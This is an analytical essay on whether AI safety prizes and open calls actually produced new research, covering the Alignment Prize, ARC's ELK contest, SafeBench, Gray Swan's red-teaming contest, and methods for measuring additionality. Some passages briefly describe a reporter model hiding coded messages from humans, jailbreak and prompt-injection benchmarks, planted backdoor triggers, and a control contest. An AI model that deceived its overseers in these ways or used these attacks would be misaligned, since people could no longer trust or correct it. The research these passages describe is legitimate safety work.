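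Optimism's *Retro Funding 2025* (2024) acknowledges that important contributors repeatedly called the programme too unreliable to motivate their work, because they did not know when the next round would be or how the judges would measure their impact. It also admits that Optimism lacked enough evidence that the rewards had caused significant growth. These admissions are fairly credible because Optimism was arguing for continuing the programme. They also support the third and fourth premises of the expectations argument, at least in reverse, because people who could not predict the rewards did not plan around them.

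Optimism responded by promising more regular payments and consistent rules in 2025. It had already set aside 850 million of its own tokens for the programme, but this did not oblige it to keep paying. In its *Guide to Season 9* (late January to early June 2026), Optimism announced that it would pause the programme for at least 12 months to reconsider its strategy. A developer who relied on the promise and began a year-long project in mid-2025 would have finished it with no programme to apply to.

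## What AI safety prizes and open calls have bought so far

The AI Alignment Prize ended because fewer and fewer people entered, whereas Optimism paused its rewards while developers still wanted them. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the prize from 2017 to 2019 with money from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In each of four rounds, entrants submitted their own articles and the organisers paid for the best ones. The payouts add up to $60,000, though the total is sometimes quoted as $50,000.

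| Round | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Prize money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| Second | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| Third | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| Fourth | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The last round offered more than five times as much money per entry as the first. That should have made entering more attractive, and one participant in the online discussion afterwards expected entries to level off for this reason. Slepnev thought the novelty had worn off. Another participant suggested that about 30 people had entered early on and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to write. Both explanations could be true, and the earlier model would predict the second if newcomers lower their estimate of their own chances after seeing who wins.

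### What the Alignment Prize's entrants would have done anyway

Some people complained that the prize had paid for existing work. One of them had stopped thinking about the prize after concluding that most winners would be established researchers. Another went through the awards and could not find a winner with a full-time project outside alignment.

The sums make the complaint believable. Someone who never entered estimated that a winning entry would have taken about a month of work, and even in the last round the expected prize per entry was only $2,000. Slepnev agreed that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was the stronger incentive, but that the prize offered little of it.

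A prize of a few thousand dollars can be enough to get someone to spend a few days writing up what they already know. Vanessa Kosoy won an award for an essay setting out a research agenda based on learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn. She said that without the prize she would probably not have written it, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, but an essay seemed suitable for this prize.

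The ideas in Kosoy's essay were presumably not new to her, so in one sense the prize rewarded existing work. But other researchers cannot build on an agenda until its author writes it down. If Kosoy was right about what she would have done without the prize, the essay would have appeared much later or not at all.

Alexander Turner's account suggests that the prize had much less effect on his work. Turner won in the third round for work on "whitelisting", which limits an AI system's side effects by listing the kinds of change it may make to the world. He developed the idea in his spare time for an application to an AI safety research centre, then extended it for a statistics course. He spent perhaps 5 to 10 hours a week on it over a few months. Another researcher's criticism prompted a follow-up article, which took him about 13 hours, including 5 on its appearance. He would have had the application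 and the course without the prize, so he probably would have done most of this work anyway.

Turner's account is more credible than Kosoy's because he gave the prize less credit than he could have. Kosoy had a slight reason to praise the prize because she might win it again if it continued, though she also said that writing the essay was the right decision regardless of the prize.

Other participants mostly described small effects. One had considered writing more to win the money but did no extra work. Another had missed the last deadline and was preparing an entry for a fifth round, which was never held. These people chose to comment, and there were 99 entries, so the discussion cannot show what share of the work was new. Newcomers who lost were the most likely to have started work for the prize, but they had the least reason to still be reading about it.

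Some participants defended the early awards as a way to change expectations over a longer period (see the previous section). Slepnev concluded instead that beginners need small, gradual rewards, perhaps a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring, rather than a high-stakes competition. That makes sense if the goal is to bring new people into the field. Kosoy's case suggests that a small prize can be good value when the goal is to get experienced researchers to write down what they know.

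### New people and new ideas

Christiano aimed his next prize partly at beginners. His non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had published a report on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows. In ARC's example, a system guards a diamond in a vault. If thieves steal the diamond and hack the camera, the system may know the diamond is gone while people watching the video still see it.

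ARC wants to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions about what is really in the vault. But training might instead produce a reporter that gives the answer a human would believe after watching the video. Both reporters give the same answers whenever humans are right, so correcting wrong answers in those cases cannot distinguish them.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for any training method that survived all the counterexamples it had listed, and $50,000 for one that it found sufficiently promising and had not already considered. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and that ARC was not trying to reward only ideas that were new to it.

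The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize. Several proposals contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

Many entrants, for example, suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with some other task. They hoped that honest answers would be the most useful. But a reporter could choose its words to hide a code that the second system would understand and humans would not. Entries that failed in this way received at most an honourable mention. Some entrants anticipated the problem and restricted how the reporter could phrase its answers. To defeat these entries, ARC had to assume that the reporter hid its code in claims nobody could check,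 such as what was happening on the far side of the Moon. ARC awarded them prizes because it had needed this extra assumption.

Very little of this was earlier work repackaged for the prize. ARC had only recently published the problem in detail, so few people could have had a finished answer. It had also rewarded existing proposals separately, paying four people a total of $11,000.

A new proposal is worth little to the field, though, if the organisers have already thought of it. ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. It may have partly caused this convergence, since everyone started from the same report, with the same example and the same list of failed approaches. The convergence was useful as weak evidence that ARC had not missed an easy solution, but that evidence was probably not worth $274,000.

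The stronger case for the contest is that it found capable people. Someone who independently reaches an approach that took specialists months to find has shown they can do this kind of research. Whether the contest created new researchers depends on what these people were doing before it and what they did next.

Some winners were already well connected. In the first batch of awards, worth $70,000, Jacob Hilton won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000. He had already co-written a 2021 paper on WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, would have received $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board.

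At least two of these winners stayed in the field. Hilton later joined ARC, and Sam Marks, who won $20,000, went on to do alignment research at Anthropic. But people who spend weeks on an obscure problem are usually interested in the field already, so both might have ended up there anyway. The contest cost $274,000, not counting ARC's time. That is about $55,000 per researcher if it brought in five who would otherwise have done something else, and the full amount if it brought in only one. To find out how many it brought in, ARC would have to compare the later careers of winners with those of people who narrowly missed a prize.

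It is also hard to say who produced an idea. One person who won a prize for an earlier proposal thought he would have been about half as likely to come up with it if he had not read a comment by another entrant, Scott Viteri. He used the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have contributed:

*Viteri's share = ½ × 0 + ½ × 50% = 25%*

Viteri adds nothing if he contributes first, because his comment alone does not produce the proposal, but he raises the chance of the proposal from 50% to 100% if he contributes second. On this basis, the winner suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money, and believed that the Alignment Research Center had done so. Few prizewinners make this calculation in public. It includes other people's help in the counterfactual, which a judge looking only at the winning proposal would miss.

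### When the SafeBench winners began

SafeBench offered prizes for benchmarks that measure AI safety. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, opened it on 25 March 2024 with support from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and accepted entries until 25 February 2025. Like the Alignment Prize, it excluded work that was already public, in this case benchmarks released before the opening date. But CAIS invited people to submit papers they had already written, as long as they had published them after that date. A team could therefore enter a benchmark that was almost finished when the contest began.

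Nearly 100 teams or individuals submitted benchmarks, and eight won. Three received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each. The Center for AI Safety published the results in its 2025 newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. The table covers the three first-prize winners and one of the others.

| Winner | Prize | First public | Weeks after opening | Funders named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
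| JailBreakV | $20,000 | April 2024 | 1–5 | none |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | June 2024 | 10–14 | armasuisse; Swiss National Science Foundation |
| Cybench | $50,000 | August 2024 | 18–23 | Open Philanthropy |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | August 2024 | 18–23 | none |

All four could have begun before SafeBench opened, and one almost certainly did. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether tricks that make text-only models give harmful answers also work on models that accept images. They collected 2,000 harmful requests, generated 89,940 prompts by attacking eight language models, and combined the 5,000 most effective with images to make 20,000 test cases. They then added 8,000 image-based attacks and ran all 28,000 cases on ten models. They are very unlikely to have done all this and written it up in the five weeks after SafeBench opened.

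The paper's reference list has better evidence. Luo and colleagues looked up OpenAI's usage policy on 12 January 2024, more than ten weeks before SafeBench opened, and used it to decide which kinds of request to include. They looked up the model they used to remove near-duplicate requests on 19 January, and the image generator on 24 March, the day before the contest opened. Authors sometimes record such dates carelessly, but these follow the order in which the researchers would have needed each item.

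*AgentDojo* (2024) is harder to date. It uses 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests to check whether an AI agent that reads emails or websites will obey malicious instructions hidden in them. A strong team might build that in three months. But two of its creators had funding from armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, and from the Swiss National Science Foundation, so they had the money to do the work without a prize. Invariant Labs, which developed AgentDojo with the university ETH Zurich, describes it as part of their joint research. Its creators also presented it at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, which would have been reason enough to finish it that year.

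*BackdoorLLM* (2024), which compares ways of planting hidden triggers in language models, appeared at least 18 weeks after the SafeBench contest opened. That timing is consistent with the paper having been a response to the contest.

All four benchmarks were public about six months or more before the deadline, so the teams did not hold their work back until the last moment, as they would have in the harmful kind of retiming. But the early release dates also suggest that the teams were following their own schedules rather than the prize's.

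The dates suggest, but don't prove, that SafeBench paid for work already under way. A team that started before the prize opened could still have added something because of it. SafeBench required entrants to publish their code and data in most cases, and to separate safety clearly from general capability. Either rule could have improved a half-built benchmark. To measure any improvement, an evaluator would need to compare the finished benchmark with a draft from before March 2024.

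The prize money was also small compared with the work. With about 100 entries, the average entrant could expect $2,500. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) credits 27 people, so its $50,000 prize came to less than $2,000 each. Reputation may have mattered more, but the winners had other ways to earn it. According to the Center for AI Safety, the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had used Cybench to test leading models by the time it won.

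SafeBench may have had more effect on the other 90 or so entrants. Some of them may have built a safety benchmark for the first time, as Armadillo Aerospace learned to build spacecraft by competing for the Ansari prize, which it lost. CAIS would know who they were and could ask what they had planned before they heard of the contest.

### The grant behind Cybench

Cybench probably owed much more to a grant than to its prize. It sets AI agents 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions and measures each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records a grant of $2,937,000 for a project to benchmark AI agents' hacking abilities, led by Percy Liang, who also led Cybench. The grant, about 59 times the prize, came from an open call by Open Philanthropy for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks that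 matter in the world.

But the official award date is July 2024, only a month before the first version of Cybench appeared. Unless the money arrived before that date, or Stanford spent its own money because it expected the grant, the team had done most of the work on that version without the grant. The grant may have paid mainly for later research. So the question of whether the prize created new work or paid for work already under way also applies to the grant, which was far larger.

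The same call also produced a grant of $2,077,350 to New York University, dated the same month, for another benchmark of hacking ability, according to Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. In June 2025 a separate call led to a gift of $3,390,000 to the University of California, Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* says the gift supports tests covering every stage of a cyberattack. The three awards total $8.4 million, nearly 34 times SafeBench's total payout.

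Paying for several similar benchmarks can be worthwhile, because models improve and old tests become too easy, but it makes each benchmark's contribution harder to estimate. *Cybench* lists two earlier or simultaneous collections of hacking tasks. One had exercises for secondary school pupils that took its creators 3.5 minutes on average, and the other used university competitions. Without Cybench, safety institutes could have used these collections, but would have lacked its hardest tasks, which took human teams hours. Cybench therefore contributed mainly those tasks, or only a few months' head start if another group was about to publish something equally hard.

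### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a larger open call. In February 2026 the Institute announced £27 million for 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. That is enough to employ people, unlike any of the safety prizes above.

Whether a grant of this kind creates new work depends mostly on how the researchers would otherwise have spent their time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher costs £150,000 a year, including equipment and overheads. The average grant then pays for three years of one person's work, and the whole programme pays for 180 years. If half of these researchers would have done the same work with other money, the programme added 90 years of alignment research at £300,000 each. If 30 of those 90 years came from people who left equally useful safety work, the field gained only 60 years, at £450,000 each.

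The Institute should be able to estimate both shares by checking staff contracts and following up with rejected applicants, as suggested earlier for challenge grants. If it runs more rounds, it could also check whether groups rejected in the first round went ahead without the money. That is normally the closest an open call comes to showing what funded groups would have done without funding.

### Contests that nobody can finish early

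Some recent safety contests left entrants much less room to relabel existing work because the organisers supplied what entrants studied. In March and April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, invited the public to make AI agents do harmful things. Gray Swan's *Results Snapshot* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded. The prizes came to $171,800, or about $2.77 per successful attack.

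The organisers hid the names of the 22 models and released the 44 target behaviours in four waves. Nobody could have arrived with a finished entry, so nearly all the attempts were new, though the methods may not have been. An experienced attacker could start with tricks that had worked on other models, and may have spent the month on this competition instead of similar work elsewhere.

The number of successes also exaggerates how much the organisers learned. If participants could try every behaviour on every model, there were 968 combinations, with an average of 64 successful attacks on each. The first few successful attacks on a combination show how the model is vulnerable. Later ones probably add little, unless the organisers want many examples to train a defence.

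OpenAI ran a similar contest on gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. The contest drew more than 600 submissions, and fifteen teams later presented their results, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* by ndurner, a participant. One team's finding also held for another OpenAI model. ndurner made small updates to the results after the contest closed, which is modest evidence that some participants kept working without a prize to win.

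The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used the same approach in a $50,000 contest. They hid a trigger in a model, released the model and asked people to work out what the trigger was. An entrant might already have had a good method for finding triggers, but not the answer to this puzzle.

These contests make it much more certain when the work was done, but they limit what entrants can do. People can test a new model or search it for a trigger in a few weeks, but a contest that short is a poor way to get a new theory of how to align AI systems. Even ELK, which posed a new problem, mostly drew ideas that its organisers already had.

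### The 2026 debate

Interest in safety prizes revived in July 2026, when Oscar Delaney, whose proposal for buying data centre devices was discussed earlier, published a broader case for them. Delaney argues that prizes let a funder pay only for work that turns out to be valuable, but concedes in a footnote that the prize may not have caused the winning work. This is a large concession, because it means Delaney's main argument is about how funders can avoid bad research and offers little evidence that prizes create more good research.

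Delaney also makes three arguments specific to AI. Donors whose investments are growing quickly could pay later and keep the returns in the meantime, which might more than double what their money can fund. Future AI systems could help with the judging, so experts would not have to spend time on grant applications now. Some researchers do not want to take money from employees of AI companies, and taking it would look less awkward if independent judges awarded it.

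Paying a prize later is attractive to a donor, but it favours existing work. If a donor's money doubles in two years, a $1 million prize paid at the end of that time costs only $500,000 in today's money. A team on a salary can wait two years without needing a larger prize, but a newcomer would need one to make the wait worthwhile. The donor therefore saves the most on research that someone else is already paying for. Delaney suggests combining prizes with money up front for people who cannot afford to wait, which would help newcomers but give up some of the saving.

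The argument about AI judges depends on how good they become. Cheaper judging would let a funder assess many more entries, including those from unknown people. But a quality score for a finished paper, whether from an AI or a human, can't show whether the prize caused the work.

Among Delaney's specific ideas, a contest in AI control looks most likely to produce new work. AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Entrants would use a weak model to build a supervisor, which would have to catch a stronger model's malicious actions with a minimum reliability and limited computing power. If the organisers released the strong model on the opening day, entrants would have to do at least the testing during the contest.

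A yearly award for the best safety paper would be much easier to win with work already under way. Delaney would consider limiting such awards to researchers outside the leading AI companies, because cash is more likely to motivate them. That would probably raise the share of new work a little, since the companies already pay their own staff to do safety research, but a university group with a grant would still be eligible. Delaney thinks AI policy is a poor fit for prizes, because judging whether a policy idea is good can be harder than coming up with it.

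Austin Chen, whose company Manifold had helped run the 2023 trial of impact certificates, replied that people who like prizes underestimate how much effort it takes to get good entries. Chen said organisers have to publicise the prize, approach possible entrants, make it easy to take part and give quick feedback. Chen had become more doubtful about essay prizes but still liked ambitious prizes, particularly advance market commitments.

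Chen also thought that the size of the prize mattered little. In Chen's opinion, the book review contest on the blog *Astral Codex Ten* had turned up good writers, while Open Philanthropy's very large prizes for new causes and for criticism had produced disappointing work. This is one person's judgement of a few contests with different goals, but it fits the Victorian agricultural shows, where raising the average cash prize did not attract more entries. Chris Leong answered that money can help a new prize acquire prestige. Both could be right, since a respected judge may need little money, but an unknown organisation has to give people some reason to notice it.

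Chen also argued that prizes are good at finding talented people. Chen recalled an essay competition that Manifold ran with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, which then hired the winner as an editor. This argument, like ARC's case for the ELK contest, makes the essay itself almost irrelevant. If the funder only wants to identify people, relabelling old work does no harm, because an old essay shows equally well that its author can write. The prize's effect then depends on whether somebody else would soon have hired the winner to do equally useful work.

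Chen's advice to approach entrants directly may matter more for additionality than any of the arguments about money. An announcement on a safety forum reaches people who already read such forums, and those with nearly finished work have the most reason to respond. An organiser who writes to fifty engineers in other fields and offers to read a rough plan within a week can choose people who would not otherwise have done the work. The organiser would also know, before any of them started, roughly what each had planned to do instead.

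## How a funder can measure the difference a prize made

Organisers can collect some of the evidence needed to measure a prize's effect by asking engineers about their plans before it opens, but most funders start looking for evidence much later. *What Methods Work for Evaluating the Impact of Public Investments in RD&I* (Rosemberg, Obando and El-Rayyes, 2024) reviewed 107 evaluations of research and innovation funding for the British government and found no randomised trials. Thirty-one evaluations used another kind of statistical comparison group, but about three quarters of these studied companies, so a safety funder has few examples to copy.

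### What to count, and for how long

To estimate how much work a prize added to a whole topic, the funder has to count all the work on that topic, not only the entries. The count should start before the announcement, in case researchers heard rumours of the prize, and continue well past the deadline. Otherwise, the funder will mistake work that was only moved earlier or later for new work.

British universities face a similar deadline every few years, when the Research Excellence Framework (REF) assesses their research and helps decide their funding. *Looming REF deadlines lead to a rush in publication* (Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues, 2018) found that output rose markedly just before a deadline and quickly fell back after it. Output rose by 35%, and the rushed papers had 12% fewer citations, according to Times Higher Education's *REF cycles ‘force academics to rush out poorer quality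 research’* (2018). Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research new study shows* reports that the same researchers published more steadily in years they spent abroad, so the deadlines probably caused the rush.

Suppose a safety topic normally produces 6 papers a quarter. A funder announces a prize, and over the next six quarters the topic produces 5, 5, 6, 11, 3 and 6 papers, with the deadline in the fourth quarter. Output in that quarter is 83% above normal, but the six-quarter total is 36 papers, which the topic would have produced anyway. Some researchers held papers back for the deadline and others hurried to meet it, and the prize added no papers.

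Many machine learning projects take less than a year, so counting papers for a year after the deadline should catch most of the work that researchers brought forward. It takes longer to find out whether newcomers stay in the field. The funder should also have someone score a sample of papers without knowing their dates, since rushing can lower quality. To detect displacement, it needs to count the same people's work on other safety topics.

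### Drawing the topics at random

A funder could get the most convincing estimate by listing twelve topics it would be happy to support, choosing six at random for prizes, and later counting the papers and published code on all twelve. Because the choice was random, the two groups would differ only by chance before the draw.

Funders can assign some prizes at random, although Gould and colleagues write that this is not possible. It is impossible for most prizes, because judges have to pick the best entries, but *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie, 2017) describes a Nigerian business plan competition that assigned $34 million at random, in awards of about $50,000, and then followed applicants for five years. A lottery among applicants can measure the funding effect, while a lottery among topics can also measure the announcement effect and still let judges choose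 the winners on merit. Williams recommends small field experiments with prizes because they provide a clear counterfactual.

The funder should compare all six drawn topics with all six others, even if one prize attracts no entries or the judges withhold an award. Leaving out the prizes that failed would make prizes look better than they are. J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials, calls this an intention-to-treat comparison, meaning one that compares everyone assigned to a programme with everyone assigned to the comparison group, whether or not they took part.

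A draw costs little to run, but the funder can't choose its favourite topics and has to split its money among six. A $500,000 fund would provide about $83,000 per topic, which may be too little to attract anyone who has to start from scratch.

The main source of bias is researchers moving between the topics on the list. If each prize topic gains one paper and each other topic loses one because a researcher switched, the gap is two papers per topic, although the field has gained none. The funder can reduce this bias by choosing topics that few people could switch between, and can check for it by looking at what entrants worked on before.

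A fixed rotation of topics, like the one the Victorian agricultural society used, allows a similar comparison and eventually gives every topic a prize, but it encourages researchers to time their work to fit the schedule. A modern funder would do better to hold a new draw each year and publish only the topics drawn. Researchers would then have less time to prepare, so the funder should give them at least a year before the deadline.

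### What twelve topics could reveal

Even with a random draw, one group of topics may start out larger than the other. *Difference-in-differences*, the kind of comparison Sigurdson made for DARPA's driverless vehicle competition, allows for this by looking at how much each group changed:

*effect per topic = (prize topics after − prize topics before) − (other topics after − other topics before)*

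Here are invented results for twelve safety topics, counting papers in the two years before the announcement and the two years after it.

| Average papers per topic | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six topics with prizes | 12 | 18 | +6 |
| Six topics without prizes | 13 | 15 | +2 |

The estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4 papers per topic, or 24 papers in all. If the funder spent $600,000 including running costs, each additional paper cost $25,000. A funder that looked only at the prize topics would have estimated an effect of six papers per topic, and one that compared the two groups only after the prizes would have estimated three.

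Suppose the changes in the six prize topics were +12, +2, +8, +3, +9 and +2, and the changes in the other six were +7, −3, +5, −1, +3 and +1. Topics clearly vary widely for reasons unrelated to prizes. If the prizes had done nothing, 122 of the 924 ways to draw six topics from the twelve, or 13%, would still have produced a gap of at least four papers between the two groups' averages, in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the prizes' effect runs from a loss of about one paper per topic to a gain of about nine.

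The funder could have seen this problem coming. A rough power calculation gives the smallest effect that it would have an 80% chance of detecting, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm:

*smallest detectable effect ≈ 3.1 × standard deviation of the changes × √(1/6 + 1/6)*

The standard deviation within each group is about 4 papers, so the smallest effect the funder could reliably detect is 3.1 × 4 × 0.58, or about 7 papers per topic. Each prize topic would have produced about 14 papers without a prize, so the prizes would have to raise output by about half. A 16% rise, like the one associated with a gold medal for Victorian farm machinery, would be only about two papers. The funder would need about 34 topics to reliably detect an effect of four papers.

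To detect smaller effects, the funder could pair topics of similar size and growth, then toss a coin to decide which topic in each pair gets the prize. If half of the variation is common to both topics in a pair, the smallest detectable effect falls from about 7 papers to just under 6. Repeating the draw for several years would help more, although prizes from earlier rounds might still be affecting the topics. Several funders could also pool their results.

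Funders that insist on choosing the topics themselves can still use difference-in-differences, but they have to assume that topics with and without prizes would have followed the same trend if no prizes had been offered. Rosemberg and colleagues advise checking that the trends were parallel before the prizes. Even if they were, the funder may have chosen topics it expected to grow quickly, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were.

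Choosing the comparison topics before launch prevents anyone from picking the ones that make the prize look good. Williams notes that in a 2008 report, written before the pneumococcal vaccine commitment opened, a team was asked to select other vaccines for comparison.

For a single prize, Rosemberg and colleagues describe the *synthetic control method*, which combines several untreated cases into one whose past closely matches that of the treated case. A funder with data on eleven other topics could build such a match for the prize topic, then do the same for each of the others as if it had received a prize. Even if the prize had no effect, its topic would have a one in twelve chance of showing the largest jump.

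### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

A funder can also use judges' scores to compare entrants who just won a prize with those who just missed one. Their entries were probably about equally good, so later differences between the two groups are likely to be due to winning. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* and have often used it to evaluate grants.

Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani (2023), in *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines*, applied it to 13,474 graded applications to the Research Council of Norway. The council funded some applications out of order, so scoring above the line raised the chance of a grant without guaranteeing one. In such cases, the effect is

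*effect of a grant = jump in later output at the line ÷ jump in the chance of funding at the line*

If researchers just above the line published two more papers than those just below it, for example, and were 50 percentage points more likely to have a grant, a grant would have added four papers. Adda and colleagues found that a grant added about 5 articles between two and four years after the application, a period in which unfunded applicants averaged about 9. Simply comparing funded and unfunded applicants would have shown a gap of only 3.

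The method works less well for prizes. Narrow winners and narrow losers all saw the announcement and finished their entries, so comparing them cannot detect the effect of announcing the prize. Even if a prize had prompted all 40 of its entries, the comparison would find no effect on them. It would show only whether winning changed what people did next, which matters mostly to a funder that hopes to bring newcomers into the field.

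Losers may also get money elsewhere, so comparing them with winners can understate the effect of winning. In an earlier American study, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) found that an NIH grant added only about one publication over five years, and they warned that funding they couldn't observe probably hid part of the effect. Adda and colleagues think this is less of a problem in Norway, where the council is the main funder. AI safety, however, has several funders that might support a promising applicant who didn't win.

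Few safety prizes have enough entrants near the cutoff for a reliable comparison. SafeBench, for example, had eight winners. Even if all 56 proposals that won a prize or an honourable mention in the Alignment Research Center's contest had been close to the cutoff, a comparison could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more.

Collecting the data takes little extra work because the judges have to assess the entries anyway. They need to give every entry a numerical score, including the ones they reject quickly, and the funder needs to keep the scores. If several entries tie for the last prize, the funder could pick the winner at random, which would remove any doubt about whether the judges had chosen a slightly better entry.

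### Tracking what entrants write about

A funder can also measure whether researchers moved towards the prize topic, as the Swedish study of funding calls did. An analyst scores how similar each paper's title and abstract are to the prize announcement, much as Myers compared scientists' publications with NIH calls. Each researcher's average score per year shows whether their work is getting closer to the topic. The analyst then compares entrants with non-entrants who had the same seniority, field and similarity scores in earlier years.

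Matching researchers on their past papers needs only public records and perhaps two weeks of an analyst's time. But as in the Swedish study, entrants may already have been moving towards the topic, and past papers can't reveal an unpublished change of plan. The comparison would then exaggerate the prize's effect.

Relabelling would exaggerate it too, unless the analyst also compares the methods, datasets and references in each paper.

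Two other problems could hide a real effect. People who didn't enter may still have read the announcement and changed their plans, as some Victorian inventors may have done. Newcomers who have never published have no earlier work to compare, so the analyst would have to leave out the people the funder most wants to know about.

Sample size is again a difficulty. In the Swedish study, which had more than 1,200 applications, rejected applicants moved about 0.12 standard deviations closer to the call than similar scientists who had not applied. If a prize had 100 entrants and their shifts varied by about one standard deviation, the margin of error would be around 0.2 standard deviations, so the funder could not tell a shift of 0.12 from zero.

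### Dating the work

A funder can use dates to measure a prize's effect without a comparison group. The funder compares what existed on the day the prize was announced with what the entrant submitted, using preprints, drafts, code repositories and grant records. The SafeBench winners showed that a funder can learn a lot even from a paper's reference list.

If 25 of 40 entries have some trace from before the announcement, at most 15 can be wholly new. The true number is probably lower, because some teams will have started earlier without leaving a trace. A team that began a week after the announcement might also have already had a grant for the project, in which case judging by the start date alone would credit the prize too much.

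Early traces of a project can lead a funder to underestimate the prize's effect. A repository with three files from the previous spring may belong to a project that its author had abandoned until the prize revived it. The funder should therefore ask for the oldest version and compare it with the entry to see how much the team improved the work.

Programmers can change the dates recorded in their own code history, but the date a public website first received a file is harder to fake. Most entrants will have no reason to falsify anything unless the dates affect their chances. Checking each entry might take two or three hours, so 40 entries might take about three weeks of work. Rosemberg and colleagues recommend collecting ORCID numbers, which uniquely identify researchers, because they make it much quicker to find a researcher's other papers and grants.

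### Asking about plans before the announcement

Dates cannot show what a researcher was about to start, so the funder could survey a few hundred people before announcing the prize and ask what they expect to finish in the next year or two. The survey should cover many topics and not mention a prize, because people who expect one may delay their work and adjust their answers.

Researchers often fail to finish what they plan, so the funder can't assume that every planned project would have appeared without the prize. It can estimate how many would have from the completion rate on topics without prizes. Suppose the people surveyed list 50 planned projects on the prize topics and 50 on other topics. Two years later, they have finished 36 of the planned projects on the prize topics and 30 of those on other topics. They have also finished 10 unplanned projects on the prize topics and 4 on other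 topics.

*additional projects = (36 + 10) − (30 + 4) = 12*

Half of these are projects that nobody had planned, and the rest are plans that people would have dropped or postponed without the prize. The prize may only have made some of the planned projects happen sooner.

The survey would miss outsiders, since the funder doesn't know who they are. Busy researchers may not reply, and those who do may list ambitious projects in the hope of attracting money. Paying 200 people $40 each would cost $8,000 and should raise the response rate. Gould and colleagues describe a cheaper alternative from Ideas to Impact, where participants in some of the prizes were asked for an initial report on their situation. The report gives the evaluator a baseline, but participants write it after they have heard of the prize.

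### Asking entrants afterwards

The cheapest method is to ask entrants what they would have done without the prize. They can say whether it improved their work, displaced other work or changed the timing, and few records cover all three. But winners may exaggerate the prize's effect to please the funder, and even an honest answer can be badly wrong.

In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2016) measured how wrong business owners were about what would have happened to them otherwise. He asked winners of a business plan competition how they would be doing if they had lost, and losers how they would be doing if they had won. Chance had separated the two groups, so each group's actual results showed roughly what the other should have answered.

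Winners overestimated how much the award had improved their chances of running a business and how much it had helped their firms grow. A funder that relies on winners' estimates will therefore probably overestimate its own effect. Losers were fairly accurate about their chances of running a business but greatly overestimated how much winning would have helped their firms grow. Participants' answers did not even show which groups had benefited most.

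People seem to answer simple questions more accurately. In a trial of cash grants and training for young people in Africa, the economist Pamela Jakiela and co-authors found that participants had very accurate beliefs about how the programmes affected the kind of work people did. Neither study involved researchers, but both suggest asking "Would you have done this project within a year without the prize?" instead of "How much better is your work because of the prize?"

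Entrants can answer as a percentage, which lets them admit to being unsure:

*expected additional entries = sum over all entries of (1 − chance that the entry would have existed anyway)*

If a funder asks 40 entrants how likely they would have been to do the work without the prize, and their answers average 70%, the prize added about 12 entries. If only the winners reply, and they exaggerate the prize's role, this estimate of added entries will be much too high.

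One winner suggested passing a quarter of his prize to Scott Viteri, whose comment had made him about twice as likely to come up with his idea. The Alignment Research Center's awards for existing proposals ranged from $1,000 to $5,000, so he was offering to give up between $250 and $1,250. That makes his answer much more believable than praise for the funder would have been. Answers like this are useful, so interviewers should ask what else an entry depended on.

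An outside interviewer should speak to entrants after the funder has paid the winners, and promise not to pass on individual answers. The interviews should include losers, who have less reason to be grateful but are often harder to reach. Forty half-hour interviews would take about two weeks, including writing them up.

### A minimum plan for a $500,000 prize

If the funder spent the same share on evaluation as Ideas to Impact did, it would have $35,000, enough for a basic version of most of these methods. The plan below assumes the funder draws six topics from six matched pairs and allows a year for entries. The costs are rough guesses.

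| When | What to record | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The twelve topics and the rule for assigning papers to them; papers on each topic in the past two years; the plans of about 200 researchers | $12,000 |
| At entry | ORCID numbers; the oldest draft or code; current grants and their end dates; any project set aside in order to enter; the chance that the entry would have existed anyway | $3,000 |
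| One year after the award | Papers on all twelve topics; which of the planned projects people finished; interviews with winners and losers | $12,000 |
| Three years after the award | The same counts again; what entrants now work on; who uses the winning work | $8,000 |

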